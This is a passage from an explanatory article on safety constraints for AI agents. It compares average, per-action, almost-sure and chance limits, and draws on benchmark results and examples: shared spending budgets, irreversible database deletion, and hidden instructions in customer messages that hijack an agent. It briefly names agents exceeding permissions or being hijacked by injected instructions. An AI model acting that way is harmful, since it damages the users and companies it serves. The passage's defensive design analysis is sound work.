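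The GPT-5.5 results show why the missing constraint matters. The agent's completion rate on the authorised tasks doubled to 57.8%, and its safety rate on the matching forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%. But across all four kinds of task in the benchmark, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 0.6% to 4.5%. With ε at 1%, the original agent would meet the constraint but the modified one would not.

"Constraint optimization" sometimes means something looser still. The method of Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, does no training. It asks a language model to list safety rules for the task, generates several candidate actions, and combines and alters them in search of a better one. Its formula subtracts side effects from progress at each step:

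choose the action with the highest r − e.

That is a fixed penalty with a weight of 1 and no budget. An action that adds 5 units of progress and 3 of harm ranks above a harmless action that adds 1 unit of progress. The actual program is somewhat stricter, because it stops if every candidate breaks a rule. On simulated tool tasks, it reduced the share of GPT-4's runs with unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7%, but it doesn't guarantee that the share will stay below any chosen level.

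Other work trains language-model agents under constraints on something other than harm. Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization, for example, deals with the cost of running the agent and the reliability of its answers. A reliable, inexpensive agent can still open a payroll file without permission, so such a constraint doesn't replace a safety limit.

### Matching the limit to the harm

An agent that sorts incoming mail will sometimes put a message in the wrong folder. Someone can move the message back, and it matters little whether mistakes cluster, so a limit on the average number of mistakes, without discounting, works well here. Separate limits for each type of mail would stop the mistakes from all falling on one department.

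Spending is different because the money can run out. Suppose an agent buys computing time from an account that holds $500. A limit on average spending would let it overspend on some days, and a limit on each purchase would let it make any number of small purchases. An almost-sure limit on total spending, with the payment system tracking the balance, prevents both problems. If several copies of the agent share the account, each must reserve money before spending it. Otherwise, two copies that both read a balance of $100 can each spend $80 and overdraw the account by $60. Disclosures that add up over time also need a shared running total.

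For an irreversible act, such as deleting a customer database, the limit should apply to the action itself, and code outside the model should enforce it. The rule can still allow legitimate work, for example by permitting deletion once a backup exists, because the loss is then no longer permanent. The rule also has to cover actions that lead to a deletion later, such as scheduling one for midnight.

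A customer-service agent has to open messages from strangers, and a few may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it. The agent couldn't do its job if it were forbidden to open any message that could be harmful, so the designer needs a chance constraint on each episode. If a company handles a million messages a year, one per episode, and can tolerate ten successful attacks, the allowed probability of a successful attack per episode, δ, is 0.001%. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 episodes without a successful attack, and the result holds only as long as attackers don't change their methods. A CVaR limit can account for the size of the damage when attacks succeed often enough to fill the tail of worst outcomes it averages over. When successful attacks are rarer, a strict cap on what the agent can access in any one episode, such as a single customer's records,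 limits the damage however the attack works.
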